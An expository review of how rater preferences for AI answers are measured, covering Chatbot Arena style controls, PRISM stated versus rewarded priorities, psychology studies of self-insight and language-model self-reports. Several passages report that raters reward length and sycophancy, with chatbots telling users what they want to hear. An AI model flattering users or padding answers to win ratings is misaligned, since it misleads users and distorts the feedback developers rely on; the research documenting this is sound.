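A weight on length is causal if making an answer longer, and changing nothing else, would change raters' choices by the amount that the weight predicts. The best evidence comes from an experiment. A researcher could write a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, with the same claims in both, and randomly assign each rater one version to compare with a fixed alternative. This would measure the effect of only one kind of lengthening, because padding an answer with repetition is different from adding examples.

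Without an experiment, a causal reading of the weight on length requires the regression to include accurate measurements of everything else that affects the choice and is correlated with length. The exception is anything that length itself influences, which the regression should leave out. If longer answers win because they seem more thorough, adding "seems thorough" as a cue will remove much of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

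A causal weight is not necessarily a mistake by the rater, since some extra length is useful.

### Weights in real preference data

One early and influential application to AI preference data comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wanted to know whether raters encourage sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, more authoritative, funnier and so on, for 24 features in total. Each feature was therefore +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. (The main text counts 23, probably because it combines two features about agreement with the user.)

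A Bayesian logistic regression was fitted to two dozen readable features coded by a capable language model, starting from the assumption that most weights are close to zero and adjusting them to fit the data. On about 1,000 validation pairs, it predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With only 1,000 pairs, a difference that small could easily be chance.

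No single feature mattered much. The strongest raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, though four features that strong, all favoring the same response, would raise it to 72%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but authoritativeness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

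GPT-4 had coded agreement with what the user said and agreement with what the user implied as separate features. Sharma and colleagues could not reliably estimate the two features' weights because the estimates were correlated, so they reported the combined effect. This was reasonable, but it probably raised agreement's place in the ranking, since every other feature was ranked by a single weight. They also refitted the regression on six subsets of the data and after removing features one at a time, and the overall pattern held.

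These checks can't rule out confounding by something that GPT-4 never coded or coded badly. Users are often right, so agreeing with them often means being correct, and the regression can separate agreement from correctness only as well as GPT-4 coded correctness. A large dataset reduces random variation in the weights, but as the example with 100 pairs shows, it does not remove the bias that coding errors cause. These errors may therefore be a more serious problem than Sharma and colleagues argue, despite the size of their dataset. They checked labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2 as the coder, which is reassuring unless the two models make the same mistakes.

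In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a response that corrected the user and one that convincingly agreed with them. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. This shows that people sometimes prefer a false answer, but not that they prefer it because it agrees with the user, since the researchers had also selected the agreeing responses to be persuasive.

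Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, provided a different kind of data. Its rankings come from a Bradley–Terry regression in which each chatbot has a strength. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), added four cues to that regression:

logit P(A wins) = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_s z_s

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z_s is the difference between their answers on style cue s, and γ_s is that cue's weight. LMSYS divided each difference by the total, (A − B)/(A + B), because 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) matter more to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. It then rescaled the differences to make the weights comparable.

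| Cues included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was by far the most important of the four cues. The weight on lists was more than three times as large when the regression left out length, because answers with lists also tend to be long. An analyst who had measured only formatting would have greatly overestimated how much voters like lists.

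Controlling for all four cues lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The new ranking doesn't necessarily reflect substance, because the chatbots' strengths account for differences in their average quality but not for differences between answers by the same chatbot. LMSYS acknowledges that a chatbot that works through a hard problem step by step may produce an answer that is both longer and better. In that case, the length weight includes some real quality, and the correction penalizes chatbots for useful explanations.

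*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers, which a language model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 then fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. In the raw win rates that Arena published with the analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A single weight for tone, scored from negative to positive, would miss this because the best tone depends on the request.

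The same problem may explain a puzzle in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026). Oprea and Bâra studied the full Anthropic dataset, including conversations in which users ask for something harmful, and found that simple cues hardly distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. About 72–73% of each group counted as refusals, and the correlation between sentiment and being chosen was just 0.017.

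When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model four explicit cues along with the text, its accuracy on pairs rose from 72% to 83%. The cues were length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. When each cue was added by itself, toxicity helped most, raising accuracy to 78%. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions between cues. Refusal is a plausible example, since raters may reward refusals of dangerous requests and punish refusals of harmless ones, which would bring the average effect close to zero.

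Unlike a pure policy-capturing regression, the model also processes the whole text and lets the text change the effect of each cue. It can therefore represent a preference that depends on the request, but the weight on a cue reflects only part of that cue's influence, so no single number describes the preference.

Liu (2026) used logistic regression on 140,000 Arena votes to study why chatbots win, and a separate method to estimate how many dimensions the voters' preferences have. Like the other analyses of Arena data, the study pools votes from many people, so its regression weights describe the voters as a group.

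## What psychology experiments found about stated and actual weights

Researchers can use policy capturing to test a rater's claim that accuracy matters most and length hardly at all. Psychologists have compared stated with captured weights since about 1960, and for a long time most concluded that judges have poor insight into their own policies. Later experiments suggest that people often know a good deal about how they decide, at least when the cues are laid out in front of them.

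### How psychologists measure self-insight

Researchers usually get stated weights by asking judges to divide 100 points among the cues or to rate each cue's importance. A review of such methods for decision analysts (John and Edwards, 1978) also includes ranking the cues and comparing them in pairs. Researchers can then correlate the stated weights with the captured ones across the cues. Or they can predict new judgments from the stated weights and see how much less accurate the predictions are than those from the captured weights.

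These two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that Ann and Ben each judge cases on four uncorrelated cues, all on the same standardized scale.

| Judge | Weights | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Captured | 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Ann | Stated | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Ben | Captured | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Ben | Stated | 31 | 25 | 23 | 21 |

A judge whose stated weights predict well may still have little self-insight. Ann's stated weights swap her most and least important cues, so they correlate −1 with her captured weights. Predictions from the two sets still correlate 0.96, because roughly right weights predict nearly as well as exact ones. Ben's stated weights put the cues in the right order and space them in proportion, so they correlate +1 with his captured weights, but his two sets of predictions correlate only 0.88. If the cues correlated 0.5 with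 each other, the correlations between predictions would rise to 0.99 for Ann and 0.97 for Ben.

### The early studies

Ben's mistake is typical. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971) and found that judges tend to overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate how heavily they rely on a few important ones. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores or stockbrokers assessing shares from indicators such as growth potential. The review reports that every study that allowed a comparison of stated and actual weights had found "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights".

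In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) thought it fair to say that these studies had found "serious discrepancies" between stated and captured weights, but they were struck that almost all of the studies had also found at least some correspondence. The discrepancies are therefore compatible with judges knowing roughly how they weigh the evidence.

The way researchers calculated the weights may also have exaggerated the pattern. Hoffman had proposed an index of relative weight that, for uncorrelated cues, equals each cue's squared standardized weight divided by the sum of the squares. If a judge weights two cues in a ratio of 3 to 1 and accurately reports this as 75 and 25 points, the index gives them 90 and 10. The judge seems to have overstated the minor cue, but only because the index squares the weights.

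Cook and Stewart's *A Comparison of Seven Different Methods of Obtaining Subjective Descriptions of Judgmental Policy* (1975) found little difference between the methods, so the simple 100-point question may work about as well as the others. But all seven methods ask people to describe their policy, which is a different task from choosing. Tversky points to a large body of evidence that people express systematically different preferences when those preferences are elicited in formally equivalent ways. If people weigh things differently when they choose than when they reflect, their stated weights may be an honest account of their priorities on reflection and still fail to predict their choices.

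### Explanations that sound plausible

Nisbett and Wilson went further, proposing that we explain our own judgments by asking ourselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment and reporting that, rather than by observing the process that produced it.

In one experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" might make a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

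People also reported influences that had no effect. Students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so these experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that they were no better at predicting which influences would matter than the participants were at reporting them.

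An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows comes closer to policy capturing. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers independently varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

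| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Participants were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that good grades are supposed to count, but the observers, who had read nothing, were just as accurate (.98). On the other ratings, the two groups made much the same mistakes. This is what we would expect if both relied on the same common beliefs.

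The three low correlations are weaker evidence against the participants' accuracy than they seem, because each is based on only five facts. With five points, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant, so values like .14 can't rule out moderate accuracy. The figures also compare averages across participants, so the .94 does not show that any particular woman knew what had influenced her.

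Nisbett and Wilson used the same idea to explain why stockbrokers and clinicians had shown some self-insight. These people learn in training how much each indicator should count, so they could have stated sensible weights before seeing any cases. A stockbroker shows real insight only if her stated weights predict her captured weights better than a substitute does, such as the weights she would attribute to a colleague or the weights her teachers recommended. Nisbett and Wilson called such comparisons "causal theory controls" and complained that the judgment studies lacked them.

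### Picking out one's own policy

A person may know their own policy but be bad at putting it into numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this possibility in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-insight in Judgment Research* (1989) and *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992). They inferred students' policies from their judgments, then asked the students to pick out their own policy from among other people's. The students succeeded much more often than they would have by guessing. If 20 people each pick at random from the same 20 policies, on average only one of them will be right.

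This test is harder when the policies are similar. If one student cares only about price and the rest ignore it, even a vague sense of one's own priorities is enough to pick the right policy. But even people with excellent self-insight may pick the wrong one if everyone has had the same training and weighs the cues alike.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British GPs tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had captured statistically. A doctor's failure to recognize a captured policy may therefore reflect difficulty with the recognition task rather than poor self-insight. The researchers could easily have missed this without the stated policies for comparison.

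### Choosing homes and films

The best recent evidence is also the most favorable to self-insight. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited samples of about 300 Americans and had each person make 100 choices between two options. The options were hypothetical rental homes in two studies and real films in another. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards people reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

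They also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts, which the researchers described in ordinary language:

- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much

Morris and colleagues fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices. The full weighted sum, with graded weights and graded attribute values, best described only 40% of people. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone chose this way. Morris and colleagues argue that this assumption probably led researchers to misjudge how much people knew. Someone who says "I just went for the bigger one" may be describing a shortcut correctly, but a researcher who fits only the weighted sum cannot tell.

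| Average correlation between a person's stated and captured weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The second row matters because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. The third row shows that people could report more than which attributes they had ignored. They were worse at identifying their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% got all three right, compared with the 17% that Morris and colleagues expected from guessing.

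These correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

The experiment also included a control that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. New participants each saw all of one original participant's choices and estimated that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the original participants' by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers still did fairly well, especially with homes, which suggests that some of the original participants' accuracy could have come from common sense or from noticing what they had picked. But both groups had common sense and the record of choices, so these can't explain why the original participants were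 more accurate. The original participants might still have relied on private beliefs about themselves ("I could never live in a small flat") rather than direct awareness of how they chose. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

For deciding whether to trust stated weights, the variation between people matters more than whether the weights come from introspection or a more ordinary kind of self-knowledge. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of their insight.

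The conditions favored self-insight. The experimenters told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave them a table that named every attribute. Morris and colleagues note that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it hasn't been named. Participants were also expressing their own preferences, whereas a rater who checks answers for accuracy is trying to estimate something external.

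### When the weights differ for other reasons

A judge can have perfect self-insight and still seem to lack it, simply because captured weights are estimates. Take a judge with a linear consistency of 0.8 who uses eight uncorrelated cues, and suppose that her true standardized weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the cues. With 50 judgments, the standard error of each captured weight is √(0.36/41), or about 0.094. Even if she states her true weights exactly, they will correlate only about

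√[0.1² / (0.1² + 0.094²)] = 0.73

with the captured ones. With 200 judgments the figure would be 0.92. If the cues were correlated, so that the others could predict half of each cue's variance, it would be about 0.6 with 50 judgments. Estimation error also spreads the captured weights further apart than the true ones, which would make an accurate judge seem to overstate the minor cues, as in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review.

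Analysts can check for this by estimating a judge's weights separately from each half of the judgments. If the two sets of weights differ, the judge's stated weights can't match both. Morris and colleagues instead ran simulations, which showed that they needed many choices per person and that their models could recover the weights of artificial decision-makers. Correlated cues may still partly explain why people did worse with films, since real films with good dialogue probably tend to have good plots too.

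Judges and analysts may also mean different things by "important". A doctor might call a patient's blood pressure important because she always checks it, even if it rarely changes the prescription. The second study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* recorded which information 30 GPs selected while they made their judgments. With such a record, researchers can separate what a doctor looks at from what affects the decision.

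Other mismatches arise because people imagine a different range when they state their weights than the one they see in the task. Someone who says rent matters most may be imagining rents from $800 to $3,000. If every home in the task costs between $1,400 and $1,500, rent will hardly affect their choices. The analyst can prevent this by telling people the range first and asking how much a change from one end to the other would matter. In the homes studies, people stated their weights after 100 choices, so they already knew the ranges.

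Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's intuitive predictions when more cues were available or when the other cue was more valid. His results fit an averaging model, in which a cue's influence is its weight divided by the total weight of all the cues. For example, a cue with a weight of 2 has two thirds of the influence when paired with a cue of weight 1, but only one third when paired with a cue of weight 4. A judge whose underlying weights never changed would have different captured weights in these two tasks, and a single set of stated weights could not match both. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by showing all nine attributes in every choice.

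Finally, the analyst may have measured the cues badly, as in the earlier example of a rater who ignored length but seemed to reward it. Researchers have this problem when they study judgments of ordinary text, but not when they show judges a table of cue values or vary the facts, as Nisbett and Bellows did.

One of Nisbett and Wilson's results is hard to explain in any of these ways. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked directly. Some were no doubt correct, since a few people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, and others may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. But the study had no correlated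 or badly measured cues that could have misled the researchers. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of position, order and contrast with the previous item, because nobody thinks of these as reasons for liking something.

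## What raters of AI responses say they want and what they reward

Chen and colleagues tested how well people's stated priorities match their ratings of chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. This setting is less favorable to a match than a choice between rental homes in a table that names every attribute, because raters have to judge from the text alone how informative or safe an answer is.

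### Survey first, ratings second

In late 2023, 1,500 participants used sliders to show how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. Most then held about six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to limit the influence of length. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favorite opening answer had done on seven of the attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

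These last two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggested that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the weak correlation. Participants may also not have known what they rewarded.

To investigate, Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 opening answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. They computed twelve features from the text of each answer. They designed seven of these to match the attributes in the survey, while the other five, including length and formatting, had no counterpart there. Their main regression was

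rating = c + m + p + Σ β_k x_k + error

Here x_k are the features, β_k are their weights, and the constants c, m and p stand for the conversation, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Because c absorbs whatever the answers in a conversation share, such as the prompt and how generously the participant rates, each weight comes from comparing one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt. This is policy capturing with the raters pooled.

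| Feature | Counterpart in the survey | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight even though the models were supposed to keep their answers short. The model and position constants alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey-based features raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%, so the features didn't capture most of what made participants prefer one answer to another.

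The length weight is not a causal effect. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may have had room to say something useful. The weight was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, they still tended to prefer the longer one, but the weight was only 1.84.

### Three measures of the same attribute

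If people know their own priorities, someone who says safety matters a great deal should reward safe answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each participant's weight on a feature depend on their stated priority:

weight of person i on feature k = β_k + γ_k S_ik

S_ik is how important person i rated attribute k compared with the other six, in standard deviations of that person's own ratings. The measure has to be relative because nearly everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness close to the top of the scale. A positive γ_k means that people who gave attribute k higher priority also gave its feature more weight.

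The seven values of γ_k averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25 (p = 0.30). On average, stated priorities had no detectable effect on the weights. The clearest exception was that participants who rated helpfulness as more important in absolute terms gave more weight to relevance.

The near-zero average may reflect crude text features rather than poor self-insight. The feature for factuality counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, so an invented "27%" would have raised an answer's score. It was almost unrelated to how factual participants found their favorite answers (a standardized association of 0.01), while length had a stronger association (0.09). Counts of phrases such as "be careful" also did not indicate whether people thought an answer was safe.

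Chen and colleagues therefore compared three measures of each attribute:

- The text proxy is the single feature designed to match the survey item.
- The lens composite is a weighted sum of all twelve features. The weights reflect how well each feature predicts participants' ratings of the attribute, so the composite for factuality can include length.
- The perceived profile is the average rating that other participants gave the model on that attribute. It is the same for every answer the model wrote. Before averaging, the researchers removed the part of each rating that the rater's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about safety tend to see more of it.

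The composites and profiles were built from a random half of the participants and applied to the other half, so no participant was tested with measures that included their own perceptions.

| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, tested separately | Average γ, tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Perceived profile | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who ranked an attribute highly gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found strong on it. This is hard to explain if they had no insight into their priorities. Matching each priority with the profile for a different attribute gave an average of −0.06, so a taste for good models alone doesn't explain it either. A better explanation for the near-zero result with the text proxies is that participants were describing the qualities they perceived, and the proxies measured something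 else.

Chen and colleagues call this explanation plausible but do not rule out others. A profile averages many people's ratings, so it contains less random error than a measure based on one short text, which alone could explain some of the gap. The lens composites were especially noisy and did not differ clearly from either other measure. Participants had also rated only the answers they liked best, so the profiles leave out the models' failures. The alignment was modest, since even 0.93 is small next to the 5.56 for length.

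None of the three measures shows whether an answer was true. By these measures, a rater who cares about accuracy but is convinced by an invented statistic would appear to have good self-insight. The finding that people reward what seems factual to them is therefore only slightly reassuring to a developer who wants accurate answers.

Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped analysis plan but did not register it publicly. The plan included the test with text proxies and, as a secondary check, a simpler version of the profile test. They later added the lens composites, the three-way comparison, and the analyses of written feedback and individual differences described below. These additions are exploratory and need testing on new data.

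### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used text-matching rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%.

These requests did predict the weight on length. Each participant's score was the share of their other conversations in which they asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which they asked for longer ones. A one-unit increase in this score was associated with a length weight 6.16 points lower. For example, someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who made no requests. The link was weaker but still clear when the score used only earlier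 conversations (−3.50 points per unit), so people were not just describing ratings they had already given. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the length weight.

The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder identified, and about a quarter of the requests the rules flagged were mistakes. The true relationship could therefore be stronger or weaker than the estimate.

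Participants' reasons for particular choices were less useful for this purpose. Participants who said they chose an answer for its factuality usually also rated it as factual, but the reason had little connection with the measured features. They gave the reason and the rating at the same time and in similar words, so some of the agreement between the two may come from wanting to be consistent. A developer who collects such reasons learns how raters perceived the answer but still has to measure length separately.

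### Stable differences that six conversations cannot recover

Some participants consistently cared more about length than others. Chen and colleagues estimated these differences with a multilevel model that also let each weight vary from one conversation to the next. The length weight averaged 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter answers on the whole. Five of the twelve features showed stable differences between participants after correction for multiple tests.

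But when the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average across the features.

Both results can be true. If 1,396 coins with different biases were each tossed six times, the number of heads would vary more across the coins than if they were all fair, which would show that the biases differ. But six tosses reveal very little about any particular coin. Similarly, ratings from a large group can show that people differ even if nobody has rated enough answers to reveal their own weights.

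To check this, Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size. For length, the estimates from the two halves correlated at just 0.044. This correlation equals the share of variance in the estimates that comes from true differences, so the error variance in each half is about 22 times the true variance. With all six conversations, the reliability would still be only about 0.08, so a multilevel model would keep about 8% of a participant's estimated deviation from the average.

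If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of conversations, a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations, or some 240 rated answers. This figure is rough and possibly too high, because estimates from only three conversations are especially erratic. The evidence for stable differences also depends on the model's assumptions, and a second method with weaker assumptions could not rule out that everyone gives length the same weight.

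As a result, personal information hardly helped to predict which answers participants would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly.

| Change to the prediction model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add written requests from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own estimated weights | −0.02 |
| Add survey priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
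| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better model for everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 |

*Drift* (2025) notes that each PRISM user contributed at most 50 instances, too few to build a trustworthy reward model for that person.

### The same people two years later

In 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a second experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 92% agreed that the description of desired AI behavior they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. The participants then compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which.

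| Version of the model | Chosen after the opening answer |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, with a component learned for each person | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| No additional training | 22.0% |
| Given a written profile of the participant | 17.7% |

Training the model on people's ratings clearly helped, but tailoring it to the individual added little. Participants rated conversations with the personalized version 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with the pooled version. It is similarly difficult to make rater-specific reward models better than pooled ones.

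The written profile made the model less popular than no profile at all, but this is weak evidence against stated preferences. Half of the participants' profiles contained only demographic details, while the other half's also summarized their past conversations and ratings. The versions with a profile also wrote the shortest answers, and the penalty in participants' choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. They also note that prompting would probably work better with larger, more capable models.

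Length was again a strong predictor. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, enough to raise one of four otherwise equal answers from a 25% chance to 34%. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after controlling for length. In 2023, the main themes in participants' descriptions of the behavior they wanted had included factuality and professionalism. Someone who asks for a professional assistant may still enjoy flattery, so these descriptions are consistent with the ratings, but they would not have predicted the preference for sycophancy.

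### Sixty readers of fiction

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about creative writing in *LiteraryTaste*. Sixty people answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one short passage from each of 100 pairs. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, and training on 15 choices was enough for about 70%. The best models that used the survey answers reached only 62–63%.

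This comparison overstates how much a modest number of choices is worth relative to a survey. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score on the ten held-out choices. If you guessed ten choices by coin flip and repeated this ten times independently, your best score would average about 74%. The ten rounds were not independent, so the inflation was smaller than that, but it could still be large. A logistic regression trained on each person's choices, with no such selection, was right about 62% of the time, about the same as the best models that used the survey.

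Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed relevant tastes, that 60 people may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that survey answers may conflict with choices. The first possibility is a measurement mismatch like the one in PRISM. A reader who values a gripping plot can hardly apply that preference to a random 150-word extract.

### Automated raters

Developers also use language models as raters, and some have models stand in for particular people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values, stated preferences and four conversations. GPT-4o identified the participant's favorite version 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participant's own numerical ratings from the same session identified the favorite 69% of the time. Many of GPT-4o's errors were related to the order of the conversations.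 It ranked the first one listed best 34% of the time and the last one 15%.

One advantage of automated raters is that researchers can give them known weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models to report them.

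The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the learned ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers barely correlated with the learned weights, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

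The training also improved reports about characters for whom the models had learned no special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That result is harder to interpret because the weights for these characters came from the model's general knowledge. Another model might have predicted them just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate self-reports are not enough to demonstrate introspection. The report must also depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reconstruct from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not merely be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number crosses a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in this sense.

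Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls, but note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing how they decide, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues also leave open. Singh and colleagues' own experiments concern other studies. In one experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input matched language models at predicting labels derived from the models' internal activity. In another, models often misidentified a misleading prompt as direct interference with their activations.

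A developer auditing an automated rater can ignore this dispute if they can estimate the rater's weights from its choices and compare them with the weights it reports. The mechanism matters more when they want to rely on a report they can't check, because training that improves reports about condos may not improve reports about, say, a preference for flattery. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and these models were describing a short list of named attributes, which is much easier than explaining a judgment of free text.

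### What a survey or guideline can tell a developer

A preference survey can identify the broad qualities people want, and this evidence suggests that their answers are informative, but a survey can't show what a reward model will learn from the same people's ratings. A developer who saw only PRISM participants' average importance rating for factuality, 89 out of 100, would have no reason to suspect that length had the largest weight of the twelve measured features. Finding that out requires measuring length and regressing the ratings on it.

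More specific questions would probably help. The requests about length suggest that people can say something useful about a property they can see, so a survey might ask whether they prefer a 50-word or a 150-word answer. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such questions against later choices. PRISM cannot show whether such questions would help, because its participants raised length spontaneously, and people who do so may have unusually strong preferences.

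Written guidelines tell raters what they should reward. PRISM deliberately gave participants no definition of a good answer, so its data cannot show how well raters follow one. A developer could find out by estimating raters' weights before and after introducing a guideline. If the guideline tells raters to ignore length but their weight on length stays the same, they either did not try to follow it or could not.

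Some preferences are also hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that use written criteria to predict real verdicts, such as votes and prizes, with models trained on the full text. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Ordinary guidelines would probably capture less, since Spangher and colleagues used algorithms to search the data for criteria that predicted the verdicts. They also found that the more a preference model emphasized written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. A guideline for rating short stories could therefore make ratings more uniform while leaving out some of what readers like about the stories.

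## How often the same rater gives a different answer

A rater who picks the longer of two answers on Monday may pick the shorter one when shown the same pair on Thursday. A reward model receives only the text, which is the same both times, so it cannot predict both choices correctly. A rater's repeat agreement, the share of repeated cases on which they give the same verdict, therefore limits how well any model can predict their labels.

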